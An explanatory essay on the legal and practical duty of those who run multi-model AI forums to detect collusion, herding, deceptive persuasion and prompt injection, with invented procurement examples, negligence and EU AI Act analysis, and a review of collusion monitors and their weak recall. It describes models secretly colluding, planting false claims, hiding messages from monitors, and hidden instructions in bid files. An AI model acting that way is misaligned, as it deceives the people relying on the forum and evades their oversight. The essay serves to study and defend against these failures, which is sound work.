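# The duty of those who convene AI forums to watch for collusion, herding and manipulation

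## What an AI forum is, who convenes it and how it can fail

An AI forum is a structured discussion among several AI models that ends in a vote, a recommendation or a decision for people to use. Its convener is the person or body that sets it up, admits the models, supplies what they read and can stop the discussion. Each model instance that takes part is a participant. No known statute names forum conveners as a class, so any duty they have to watch the discussion must come from more general law, chiefly negligence, agency, competition and AI law.

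The participants are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. The case for using several of them rests on evidence that discussion can improve their answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, trying to agree, and afterwards each answered alone again. On the first task, estimating the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar, the groups' agreed figures had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for plain averages of the same models' initial estimates. The researchers also found gains in judging conference papers, spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting World Cup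 matches. Groups of copies of a single model did not benefit from discussion. The experiments used cheap models on questions with some kind of answer key, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models or to matters of judgement.

### From admission to report

Suppose a city agency has two bids, A and B, for a contract to maintain its street lighting. It asks five models from three developers to discuss the bids over four rounds and recommend one. Later sections will return to this invented example.

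The agency first chooses the five participants: two models from the first developer, two from the second and one from the third. It writes their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else, and gives each participant the published award criteria and both bids. Each participant then names a bid and gives reasons before seeing any other participant's answer, and the agency stores these blind first answers. In each of the four rounds, every participant reads all the earlier messages and posts one of its own. The participants then vote. The result, the count, the main reasons and the transcript go to a panel of officials, which decides whom to recommend for the contract.

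The closest research set-up is in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), where Mohsin and Rahman ran groups of three to eight AI participants through four public rounds and a vote between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. Their 50 committee scenarios include hiring, auditing and research funding. In the main runs, one model, Qwen3-14B, played every participant, so the groups lacked the mix of developers that the city has.

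Other designs change how the discussion runs or how it ends. The framework in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) has three rounds by default, then ends in one of several ways: each model casts one vote, ranks the answers or spreads 25 points over them, or a neutral judge model decides. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) describes councils in which four models answer a case separately and rank one another's anonymised answers, and a chair model then writes the conclusion. In one protocol compared in *DeliberationBench* (2026), each of five drafts has its own defender, and a judge picks the winner after rebuttals and closing arguments. Perplexity's Model Council, a commercial product, sends a question to three developers' models and has a fourth model combine the replies, according to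 Thomson Reuters.

Public bodies already use AI to evaluate bids, though the documented cases each involve a single system. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026), a Chinese state media report, describes an elevator tender in Hefei that an AI system evaluated in 15 minutes, a task that would typically have taken five human experts three and a half hours. The human panel unanimously approved the system's conclusions. In the United States, no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

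### What the convener controls and what it can see

The city agency decides who takes part, what their prompts say, which documents they read, whether they have any channel besides the public discussion, who speaks first and when the discussion stops. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's industry department, call this position "singular governance", meaning that one organisation has authority over every agent in the system. The agency keeps that position even though the models run on their developers' computers, because Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and its model vendor as joint deployers of one agent. But the agency could easily lose it, for example by letting a bidder's own AI agent, which the agency does not govern, into the discussion to answer questions about the bid.

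A convener is less able to see what happens in a forum than to control it. The public transcript is the easiest record to read. Private channels are harder, though the convener can log them if it built them. A model can also hide a private message inside ordinary-looking text in the public transcript. Whoever wrote the prompts can see them. The activations, the numbers inside a model while it generates each word, are the hardest to read.

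In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside evaluators' access to a model into levels that apply equally well to a convener. With black-box access, a user can send the model text and read its output, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities it assigned to its words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. A customer who uses a model through its developer's interface normally has only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access for third parties as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion, and if auditors struggle to get it, a city agency is unlikely to do better. A convener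 can avoid this limit by running openly published models on its own machines, as Mohsin and Rahman did.

Mohsin and Rahman's monitor has access to every public message and the activations behind it, but not to the prompts or any private channel. The city agency wrote the prompts and can log the channels, but it has no access to activations. A detection method that works well with the monitor's access may therefore be unusable with the agency's. The agency can find a secret instruction in any prompt it can read just by reading it, but a disposition trained into a model's weights would not show up there.

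### Different causes, the same vote

Suppose the forum ends five to nil for bid B. The panel will want to know how the forum reached that result, which it could have done in at least five bad ways.

In secret collusion, some participants have a hidden agreement to steer the outcome against the forum's purpose. In tacit coordination, participants act in step without any agreement or messages between them, because they learned from similar data or came from the same developer. Other failures can arise through discussion. In herding, participants move to an answer because others hold it, although no better evidence has appeared. When a model's trained tendency to agree causes the movement, it is called sycophantic convergence. Deceptive persuasion needs only one participant, which changes the others' answers by making claims it has reason to treat as false or misleading. The cause may also lie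 outside the forum. In prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in material that a model reads, and the model follows it. Bidders for a contract have an obvious motive to do this. Mondaq's *Can Local Governments In Western Australia Use AI To Assess Tenders* warns that, even without hidden instructions, bidders may "curate" their documents so that an AI will rate them well.

Verbs like "agree", "persuade" and "collude" describe patterns of output and their effects. Reid and colleagues likewise note that their own vocabulary implies no human-like intent.

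The table gives an invented history for each cause in the city's forum, with a sound discussion for comparison.

| What went on | Blind first answers | During the four rounds | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound discussion | 3 for A, 2 for B | One participant notices that bid A's price leaves out replacement lamps; the others check and confirm it | 5 for B |
| Secret collusion | 3 for A, 2 for B | Two participants with a hidden deal play down bid B's weak points | 5 for B |
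| Tacit coordination | 5 for B | All five miss the same flaw in bid B's guarantee, so nobody raises it | 5 for B |
| Herding | 3 for A, 2 for B | The first two speakers favour B; the others switch and give no new reason | 5 for B |
| Deceptive persuasion | 4 for A, 1 for B | One participant cites a safety recall of bid A's lamps that it has reason to think never happened | 5 for B |
| Prompt injection | 5 for B | A hidden line in bid B's file told any AI reader to prefer it | 5 for B |

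The last column does not show the cause. Agreement would be strong evidence if the five answers were independent, but every failure in the table breaks that independence somewhere. Even among diverse models, agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

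The blind first answers reveal whether participants changed their answers during the discussion, but not whether the changes were justified. Sound discussion, secret collusion and herding all start from a three-to-two split. Tacit coordination and prompt injection both start from five to nil, as would an honest forum in which one bid was plainly better. Asking the participants again in private after the discussion does not restore their independence. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did this after their models had discussed conference papers, the new ratings matched the agreed value exactly for 82 of the 100 papers.

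Real cases will often mix the causes. A hidden line in a bid might lead one participant to make false claims, which then set off herding among the rest. Reid and colleagues also describe "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction copies itself from agent to agent through their messages.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by the agents' goals instead. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, conflict when their goals differ, and collusion when they cooperate where nobody wants them to, as in a market. That scheme suits someone who designs incentives, but a convener rarely knows its participants' goals, if "goals" is the right word. Sorting by cause is more useful to a convener because it indicates where to look and what to change. For example, replacing two models from the same developer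 may reduce tacit coordination but won't protect against instructions hidden in a PDF.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor is a person, program or model that watches the forum and raises alarms. An automated monitor typically gives each session a suspicion score, and the convener picks the threshold for raising an alarm. Here are nine invented sessions, four of them compromised.

| Session | What it really was | Score | Alarm at 6 or more | Alarm at 9 or more |
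|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compromised | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Sound | 8 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Compromised | 7 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Compromised | 6 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Sound | 5 | No | No |
| 6 | Compromised | 4 | No | No |
| 7 | Sound | 3 | No | No |
| 8 | Sound | 2 | No | No |
| 9 | Sound | 1 | No | No |

Recall is the share of compromised sessions that the monitor flags. With the threshold at 6, it flags three of the four compromised sessions, so recall is 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound sessions that it flags, which here is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 25%.

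AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random compromised session scores higher than a random sound one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one compromised and one sound session, and the compromised session scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it is still 0.80 at the stricter threshold, where the monitor misses three of the four compromised sessions.

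A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still catch almost no collusion. Mohsin and Rahman tested an earlier team's probe, a small classifier that reads activations, and scored it before the vote. Its AUROC was 0.76, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% its recall was 0.07, so it missed 93 of every 100 attempts at collusion. A convener who has to decide whether to interrupt a session should ask for recall at a stated false-alarm rate and treat AUROC as secondary.

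Three other things affect how useful these figures are. The first is how common compromised forums are. If one forum in a hundred is compromised, a monitor with 75% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate will raise seven or eight correct alarms and 198 false ones over 1,000 forums. The second is what the testers counted as a sound session. Mohsin and Rahman included groups that resemble colluders, such as agents that coordinate honestly in private, openly state a preference, or refuse an instruction to collude. A monitor tested only against quiet, ordinary groups will seem more accurate than it is. The third is the number of sessions tested, because low false-alarm rates take many sessions to establish. With 1,900 sound sessions, a 1% rate meant 19 false alarms. An agency that runs 50 forums a year cannot check such a rate from its own experience.

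### Before, during and after

The convener can prevent or catch a failure at three stages. Selection is the choice of participants before the forum opens. Supervision is watching and correcting the forum while it runs. Later review happens after the vote, ideally before anyone signs a contract.

A forum still needs supervision when its members are well chosen. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on systems that one organisation controls, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." It distinguishes two ways that agents can come to share an error. Similar models can fail in the same way, and the agency can reduce that risk when it picks the five. Agents can also conform to one another as they exchange messages, so testing each model alone before admission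 will not reveal how the group behaves. To counter conformity, the 2026 framework suggests blind voting and a varied speaking order. It also recommends that human overseers have the power to stop an agent or pause the work. Without that power, they can approve results but cannot meaningfully intervene.

A monitor's test results also depend on when it is applied. Mohsin and Rahman tried a rule that uses no model and only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 when applied after the vote to successful collusion, but it caught nothing before the vote because no votes had been cast. The rule also relied on knowing which option the colluders wanted, which a city agency would not know. A result obtained after the vote is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could have supervised the discussion.

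Later reviewers have more time and, if the convener kept it, the complete record. They can still fail to find a culprit. Reid and colleagues describe cases where harm came from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. Human reviewers also tend to trust automated results too readily. In Hefei, according to Xinhua, experts unanimously adopted the AI's findings in 91.17% of the 657 monitored cases that they reviewed. One would expect that rate if the system was good, but also if the experts were too trusting. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers directly by putting known-bad results into the approval queue and counting how many they catch.

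## Where the convener's duty to supervise comes from

Some possible legal sources of a duty to watch an AI forum are firmer than others. Negligence law already applies to conveners, but judges developed it mainly for physical accidents, and a forum is more likely to cause financial loss. Article 26 of the EU AI Act expressly requires monitoring, but only for certain uses and not before December 2027. The idea that a convener should supervise AI models as an employer supervises staff is still a proposal.

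### Creating a risk and taking on a task

A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care and so cause harm. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes this duty. A hospital that sets five models to discuss drug doses easily fits this rule. It could not excuse itself by saying that it merely stood by while the models talked, because it started the discussion.

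The city's lighting forum fits less well. If it recommends the wrong bid, one company loses a contract and residents pay too much, but nobody is physically hurt. Courts in common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs people only money, and a losing bidder would normally turn to procurement law instead. The city may lose the most, but if it ran the forum, it cannot sue itself. The case for a duty is stronger if the city hired a consultancy to run the forum, because the consultancy then has a client who relied on it.

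Reliance is the other main source of a duty. Someone who chooses to offer a recommendation, knowing that another person will act on it, may have to take care over it, and here the law does sometimes cover financial loss. A Canadian tribunal applied this rule to a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had suggested to a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which another page of the airline's website contradicted. Sookman (2024) explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. He won, and according to Mondaq's *BC Tribunal Confirms Companies Remain Liable for AI Chatbot Created Information*, the tribunal held that Air Canada owed the duty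 as a service provider.

A consultancy that tells the city "the forum recommends bid B" makes a similar statement. Taking care over that statement plausibly includes checking how the participants arrived at B, which the vote alone does not show. Still, *Moffatt* supports a duty to get answers right more strongly than a duty to watch a discussion. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind courts, and it had no reason to consider whether anyone should have been following the conversation. A convener that advertises a "monitored" forum would be easier to hold to a duty of supervision, because clients may rely on that word and skip their own checks.

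The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. Abungu (2026) expects this to be a serious hurdle in lawsuits over AI agents, since their specific errors can be almost impossible to anticipate. Claimants will therefore describe the risk more generally than defendants do. The city would argue that models in a group are known to follow one another, and the consultancy would answer that it could not have foreseen these five models overlooking this particular clause of the guarantee. Published research on herding makes the city's argument easier to defend each year, at least for the kinds of failure it documents.

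Even if the convener is found at fault, others may be too. The Justice Speakers Institute points out that negligence law can divide fault among a developer who fails to warn, a deployer who fails to supervise and a user who relies on the system unreasonably. In the city's case, officials who signed the contract without reading the transcript might share the fault.

### The price of one more poll

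A convener that owes reasonable care must still work out how much to do. American courts sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a failure to keep watch. A barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours in daylight.

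Suppose the city considers adding one blind poll before the vote. It would give the two bids to five fresh copies of the participating models, none of which has read the discussion, along with a list of the factual claims that came up, without names or running totals. Each copy would then choose a bid. If the participants had all moved to B while the fresh copies split, herding would be a likely explanation, and an official would review the transcript. All the figures below are invented.

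| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that herding leads to the wrong award | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of a wrong award | €200,000 |
| Share of those cases that the poll catches in time | 30% |
| Model fees and an official's time for the poll | €100 |
| Share of sound sessions that the poll wrongly flags | 10% |
| Cost of reviewing a flagged session | €2,000 |

The relevant P is the risk that the poll removes, which is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. Multiplying this by €200,000 gives an expected saving of €600 per forum. The poll itself costs €100. If all the other sessions are sound, false alarms add 0.99 × 0.10 × €2,000 = €198 on average, and reviews of genuine alarms add €6. The total burden of €304 is less than the €600 saving, so the city has a duty to run the poll.

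The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If herding spoiled only one award in 1,000, the saving would drop to €60 while the burden stayed at about €300, and the city could reasonably skip the poll. It could also reasonably skip the poll if a wrong award cost only €20,000. Leaving out the false alarms would understate the burden by about two-thirds.

The probability, the first figure in the table, is the hardest to obtain. Mohsin and Rahman staged the collusion they measured, so their results indicate how often a monitor catches it, not how often it happens. Hand conceded in a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that statistics on the probability are never available. Courts rarely apply the formula with real numbers, and those outside the United States tend to weigh similar factors without it. A convener can still use it to compare precautions before the forum opens. A cheap poll before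 an expensive decision passes the test on most plausible figures, but a full-time human observer for every low-value forum probably does not.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to an express duty to watch. Article 26 of the AI Act applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems, and a deployer is any person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its own authority. A convener fits that description. Suppose the city agency now uses its five models to shortlist job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The duties below come from the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

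| Paragraph | What the deployer must do | In the hiring forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions | Keep to the uses and settings that the instructions allow |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Name an official who understands the forum and may stop it |
| 4 | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose | Check the job criteria and application files before the models read them |
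| 5 | Monitor operation on the basis of the instructions and inform the provider where relevant | Follow the rounds, looking for the problems that the instructions describe |
| 5 | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, if there is reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Stop using the forum if it seems to mark down applicants because of their sex |
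| 5 | Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Have the contact details ready before the forum opens |
| 6 | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months | Store the transcripts, votes and any private messages that the system logs |
| 8 | As a public authority, register its use and avoid systems missing from the EU database | Check the database first |
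| 11 | Tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them | Inform the applicants |

The duty to suspend covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it would apply to discrimination against applicants but probably not to herding that merely puts the third-best candidate first. It also concerns use of the system as a whole. The article does not cover an official who has doubts about one session and might want to halt only that session.

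A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the version of Article 99 at artificialintelligenceact.eu. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The city may face no fine, because the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies.

Whether a forum is high-risk depends mostly on what it is for. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these areas. Procurement is not on the Annex III list, so the lighting forum appears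 to fall outside Article 26. The Act exempts some systems within the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which a forum that ranks job applicants will usually do.

General-purpose models complicate the question because their developers rarely sell them for one use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer is not enough if the materials otherwise suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a developer properly excludes hiring and the city uses the system for it anyway, the city may become the provider of a new high-risk system. It would then have duties beyond those in Article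 26, including designing the system so that overseers can detect anomalies, override results and stop it safely. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 obliges original providers to help new ones with documentation and technical access, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A city that ignored such an exclusion would therefore not be entitled to this help.

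None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation did not change Article 26 but postponed its start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep running an unchanged hiring forum from 2026 indefinitely without coming under the rules. In practice it would want to replace ageing models, and the Commission may have to settle in its planned guidelines whether a new participant is a significant change in design.

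Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even when Article 26 applies, it will require little of deployers. In their view, its monitoring rule "mandates only passive observation and suspension" when certain risks arise. Providers must design and describe oversight measures, but deployers, who are closest to what the system actually does, have no clear obligation to carry them out.

The text gives deployers a little more to do than this suggests. Paragraph 3 refers to "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that somebody will implement them, and paragraph 1 requires measures to ensure that use follows the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues consider that general duty too vague to cover complex oversight arrangements, and a court could agree with them. For a forum, the more serious weakness is that the duty to monitor depends on instructions from someone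 else. A developer that sells one model has little reason to explain how to spot collusion among five, so a convener could follow the developer's instructions and never look for it.

### Agents or instruments

Negligence law and the AI Act both treat the participants as tools. Some legal scholars would rather treat them more like staff, and terms such as "AI agent" encourage this. But Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent in American law must be a person, an organisation or some other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A language model cannot do either, so current law treats it as its user's instrument. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, according to Mondaq.

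At the other extreme, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, arguing that AI systems can already read and reason about laws. They accept that this would significantly change who or what can owe a duty. It would not obviously relieve the convener of responsibility, because an AI participant has no money to pay damages and an injured person would still look for a human or a company to sue.

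Zuroff (2023), in *Recognizing Operators’ Duties to Properly Select and Supervise AI Agents*, takes a position between these two. He would require operators to select and supervise AI systems properly, extending the duties that employers already have towards people their staff might harm. Victims could then sue for negligent hiring or negligent supervision of an AI system. He was responding to a Canadian bill, never enacted, that would have given people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and he thought that duties on operators might work better. One advantage is that victims would avoid some of the difficulty of proving foreseeability, presumably because they could focus more on the operator's practices and less on whether it could have predicted a particular error.

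For a forum, this proposal usefully separates choosing participants from watching them. It also raises the question of whether failing to halt is a separate wrong, which a later section takes up. But the comparison with employment fails in important ways. Employers influence staff with pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. Kolt points out that such incentives have little effect on AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom, and that AI agents often fail through incompetence where a human agent would fail through disloyalty. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that a manager can talk to a subordinate to check that they share an understanding of the job, while talking to an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. A convener mostly cannot fall back on these methods, as an employer who supervises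 loosely can, so more depends on monitoring.

Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring is adequate either. Highly capable agents may work too fast, and in too many places at once, for anyone to follow at reasonable cost. Some of their tasks, such as running a shop well, are hard to judge even with a full record. Their actions can be unpredictable, and people who need a system because it outperforms them are poorly placed to check its work. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors promising but risky, since those agents can fail in the same ways and may give people false confidence. Monitoring only identifies problems, so somebody still has to act on them.

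How much of this applies to a forum depends on its design. Speed is a weaker objection here than for an agent operating freely on the internet, because the convener sets the pace. The city's five participants post 20 messages over four rounds, which an official can read in a working day, and the agency can pause after each round. Scale becomes a problem if the agency runs hundreds of forums a week. Opacity is a problem even in a single, slow forum, because a convener without access to activations can see only the participants' text. Kolt's argument is therefore a reason to keep forums slow and records complete, and to be modest about what reading the records can reveal.

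Whether the participants count as agents or instruments matters less for the duty to watch them than for liability once something has gone wrong. A builder has to watch a crane while using it, and a foreman has to watch the crane driver. But an employer can sometimes escape responsibility for an employee who was pursuing their own business, while the user of a tool has no such defence. Conveners who hope that calling the participants "agents" will spread the blame may do better to check whether they have a defence at all. Zuroff's proposal would give claimants another way to sue without removing the existing ones.

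### A convener that only hosts

The moral case for supervision usually rests on the convener's control of the forum, its knowledge of what can go wrong, and its vouching for the result. For the city agency, all three support a duty to supervise. A hypothetical university that runs a public website for AI forums helps show how much each supports by itself. Users choose the models and supply the questions and documents, so the university hardly counts as a convener. But it provides the software, posts the results and can shut down any session.

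Being able to stop harm gives someone some reason to do so, but an off switch is only one part of control. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on research on users of AI agents to set out four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. People who are supposed to be the safeguard but lack the authority or resources for it risk becoming "liability sponges", there to absorb blame. The university has an off switch but does not write the prompts and may not understand the questions. Its control supports a duty to keep the switch working and to use it when someone reports a compromised session, but not a duty to read thousands of transcripts on subjects the university knows nothing about.

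A duty to watch cannot depend on already knowing that a session has gone wrong, because the purpose of watching is to find that out. It has to rest on the more general knowledge that forums sometimes go wrong, which the university has as much as the city does. But the university has no idea which sessions matter. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which draws a comparable line for online platforms, a host is not liable for users' illegal content while it is unaware of it, provided that it acts quickly once it knows, and it has no general duty to monitor. That rule extends to AI forums only by analogy, and it would not excuse a university that deliberately kept no records to avoid knowing.

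A host who knowingly helps participants collude can also be held liable. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel, even though it did no business in the cartel's market. Competition law concerns dealings between businesses, so the case bears on a forum only where participants act for competing firms. It does not bear on the city's five models, which all work for the city.

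Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sends an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault and neither control it nor know what it is doing at the time, because they could have taken precautions earlier. Answering for it means giving an account to those affected, which is less than accepting blame or paying damages. When the university wrote the site's rules, it could have required every forum to store blind first answers, for example, and those affected can fairly ask why it did not.

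In their account, the person in charge does much of the oversight without live monitoring, by setting rules and conditions for escalation beforehand, then inspecting the record and revising the rules afterwards. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour, which would be pointless if someone had to approve every step. A forum pauses naturally between rounds, so its convener has less reason to give up intervening during the discussion. The city could decide in advance to pause the forum if, say, three participants change their answers in one round without new evidence, and name the official who will investigate.

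The clearest difference between the city and the university is that the city vouches for its results. When the agency passes a recommendation to the panel as the outcome of a sound discussion, it implies that it has grounds for calling the discussion sound, and it can only have them if somebody checked. The university makes no such claim when it posts users' results, unless it adds a "verified" badge. Vouching invites something close to the reliance that creates duties in negligence, and of all the moral grounds it gives the strongest support for examining how a result came about. It does not always require live supervision. A convener that reviews the full transcript before releasing the result, and withholds the result when in doubt, has vouched for nothing that it did not check. Live supervision becomes necessary when the evidence will not survive the session, when participants can act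 on the outside world before it ends, or when the convener has promised it.

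## Detecting secret collusion

Researchers have tried to detect secret collusion with programs that count words, language models that read the transcript, and probes that read activations. Some of the probes got nearly perfect scores, but most of that success disappears when the test includes participants that are told to collude and refuse.

### From messages to an alarm

A collusion monitor scores each participant's message, combines the scores across rounds and participants into one risk figure for the forum, and raises an alarm if that figure passes a threshold.

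The score can come from several sources. A word-count classifier learns which words are more common in colluders' messages. A model judge reads the conversation and is asked whether a particular participant is secretly coordinating with others, and the score is the probability that it answers "Yes". An activation probe uses the participant's activations, which are the numbers computed inside the model. Mohsin and Rahman record these at the end of each public message, in three of the model's 40 layers (the successive stages of its computation). Training finds the direction in the activations that best separates colluders' messages from honest ones, and a message scores highly if its activations point in that direction. They rescale the scores so that honest messages average 0 and a score of 3 is three standard deviations above that average.

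To combine the rounds, the monitor can take each participant's latest score, its average so far or a running total. To combine the participants, it can simply take the highest score in the group, but this names only one suspect. Mohsin and Rahman also adapted a subset scan, a method that statisticians first developed to find unusual clusters on maps. For every possible group of suspects C among n participants, the scan calculates:

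S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the others) ÷ √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

Here |C| is the number of suspects. The divisor is larger for lopsided splits, because the average of one or two scores is more likely to be extreme by chance. The group with the highest S becomes the list of suspects, and its S becomes the forum's risk figure.

Suppose the city's five participants score 0.1, 2.4, 0.3, 2.0 and −0.2. There are 30 possible groups of one to four suspects, but the monitor only needs to check four of them, because the group with the highest S at each size is always made up of the top scorers.

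| Scores of the suspects | Their average | Average of the others | Divisor | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.40 | 0.55 | 1.118 | 1.65 |
| 2.4, 2.0 | 2.20 | 0.07 | 0.913 | 2.34 |
| 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 | 1.57 | −0.05 | 0.913 | 1.77 |
| 2.4, 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 1.118 | 1.25 |

The monitor therefore names the second and fourth participants. But the scan nearly always finds some group that scores above the rest, even in an honest forum, so a list of suspects means little unless S also passes the threshold. The scan is also weaker when almost everyone colludes, because it compares participants only with one another. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests with two to seven colluders, its recall was lowest, at 70%, when seven of eight participants were colluding, and a lone colluder was even harder to catch.

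To set the threshold, the convener runs the monitor on sessions it knows to be honest. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it picks a score that at most 1% of such sessions would exceed. The rule that Mohsin and Rahman use for this needs at least 99 honest sessions, or 19 for a 5% rate. An agency with 50 forums a year could wait two years to collect 99, or it could stage honest sessions using old bids.

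A threshold keeps its target false-alarm rate only if later sessions resemble the ones used to set it. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on the committee task and applied it to code reviews, the rate was 2.5%. A threshold set on code reviews produced 4.0% on the committee task. Even new wording in the participants' prompts shifted the scores. Mohsin and Rahman fixed the wording problem by setting the threshold on sessions whose wording was not in the probe's training data.

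### The near-perfect scores

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called NARCBench. Its core is 50 committee scenarios in which four participants debate and vote. In the collusion runs, two of the four have secret instructions and a private channel. The researchers trained probes on these committees and applied them to other tasks without retraining.

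All four openly published models they tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees. The best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00 on a blackjack task, where one player covertly passes information to another during table talk. Six other kinds of task, including code review and news reporting, were harder, with the best average for each model ranging from 0.72 to 0.93. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught only 38% of attempts on these tasks. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that AUROC hides this weakness and that a single check at such a strict threshold is not enough for these tasks. Mohsin and Rahman add that NARCBench has at most 36 honest sessions of this kind to test against, so a 1% rate allows no false alarms.

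Mohsin and Rahman reused the 50 committee scenarios but required the monitor to distinguish colluders from participants who refused to collude. In 300 new sessions, some participants received the same secret instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along, and then declined in the private channel. Mohsin and Rahman also built a second task, in which a board decides whether to approve a flawed change to a program. They report that the benchmark contains 2,500 committee sessions and 1,476 code reviews, but the committee sessions they list add up to 4,300. Their main comparison uses 1,000 committee attempts at collusion, of which 412 succeeded, and 1,900 sound sessions. The tests of the trained monitors used only scenarios and wordings absent from their training.

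The table shows how the monitors did before the vote. Recall is at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Monitor | What it reads | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's own probe | Activations | 7% | 0.76 |
| Model judge (Qwen3-14B) | Public transcript | 10% | 0.67 |
| Word-count classifier | Public messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Model judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | Public transcript | 25% | 0.67 |
| Decision probe | Activations | 45% | 0.91 |
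| Best activation probe | Activations | 86% | 0.99 |

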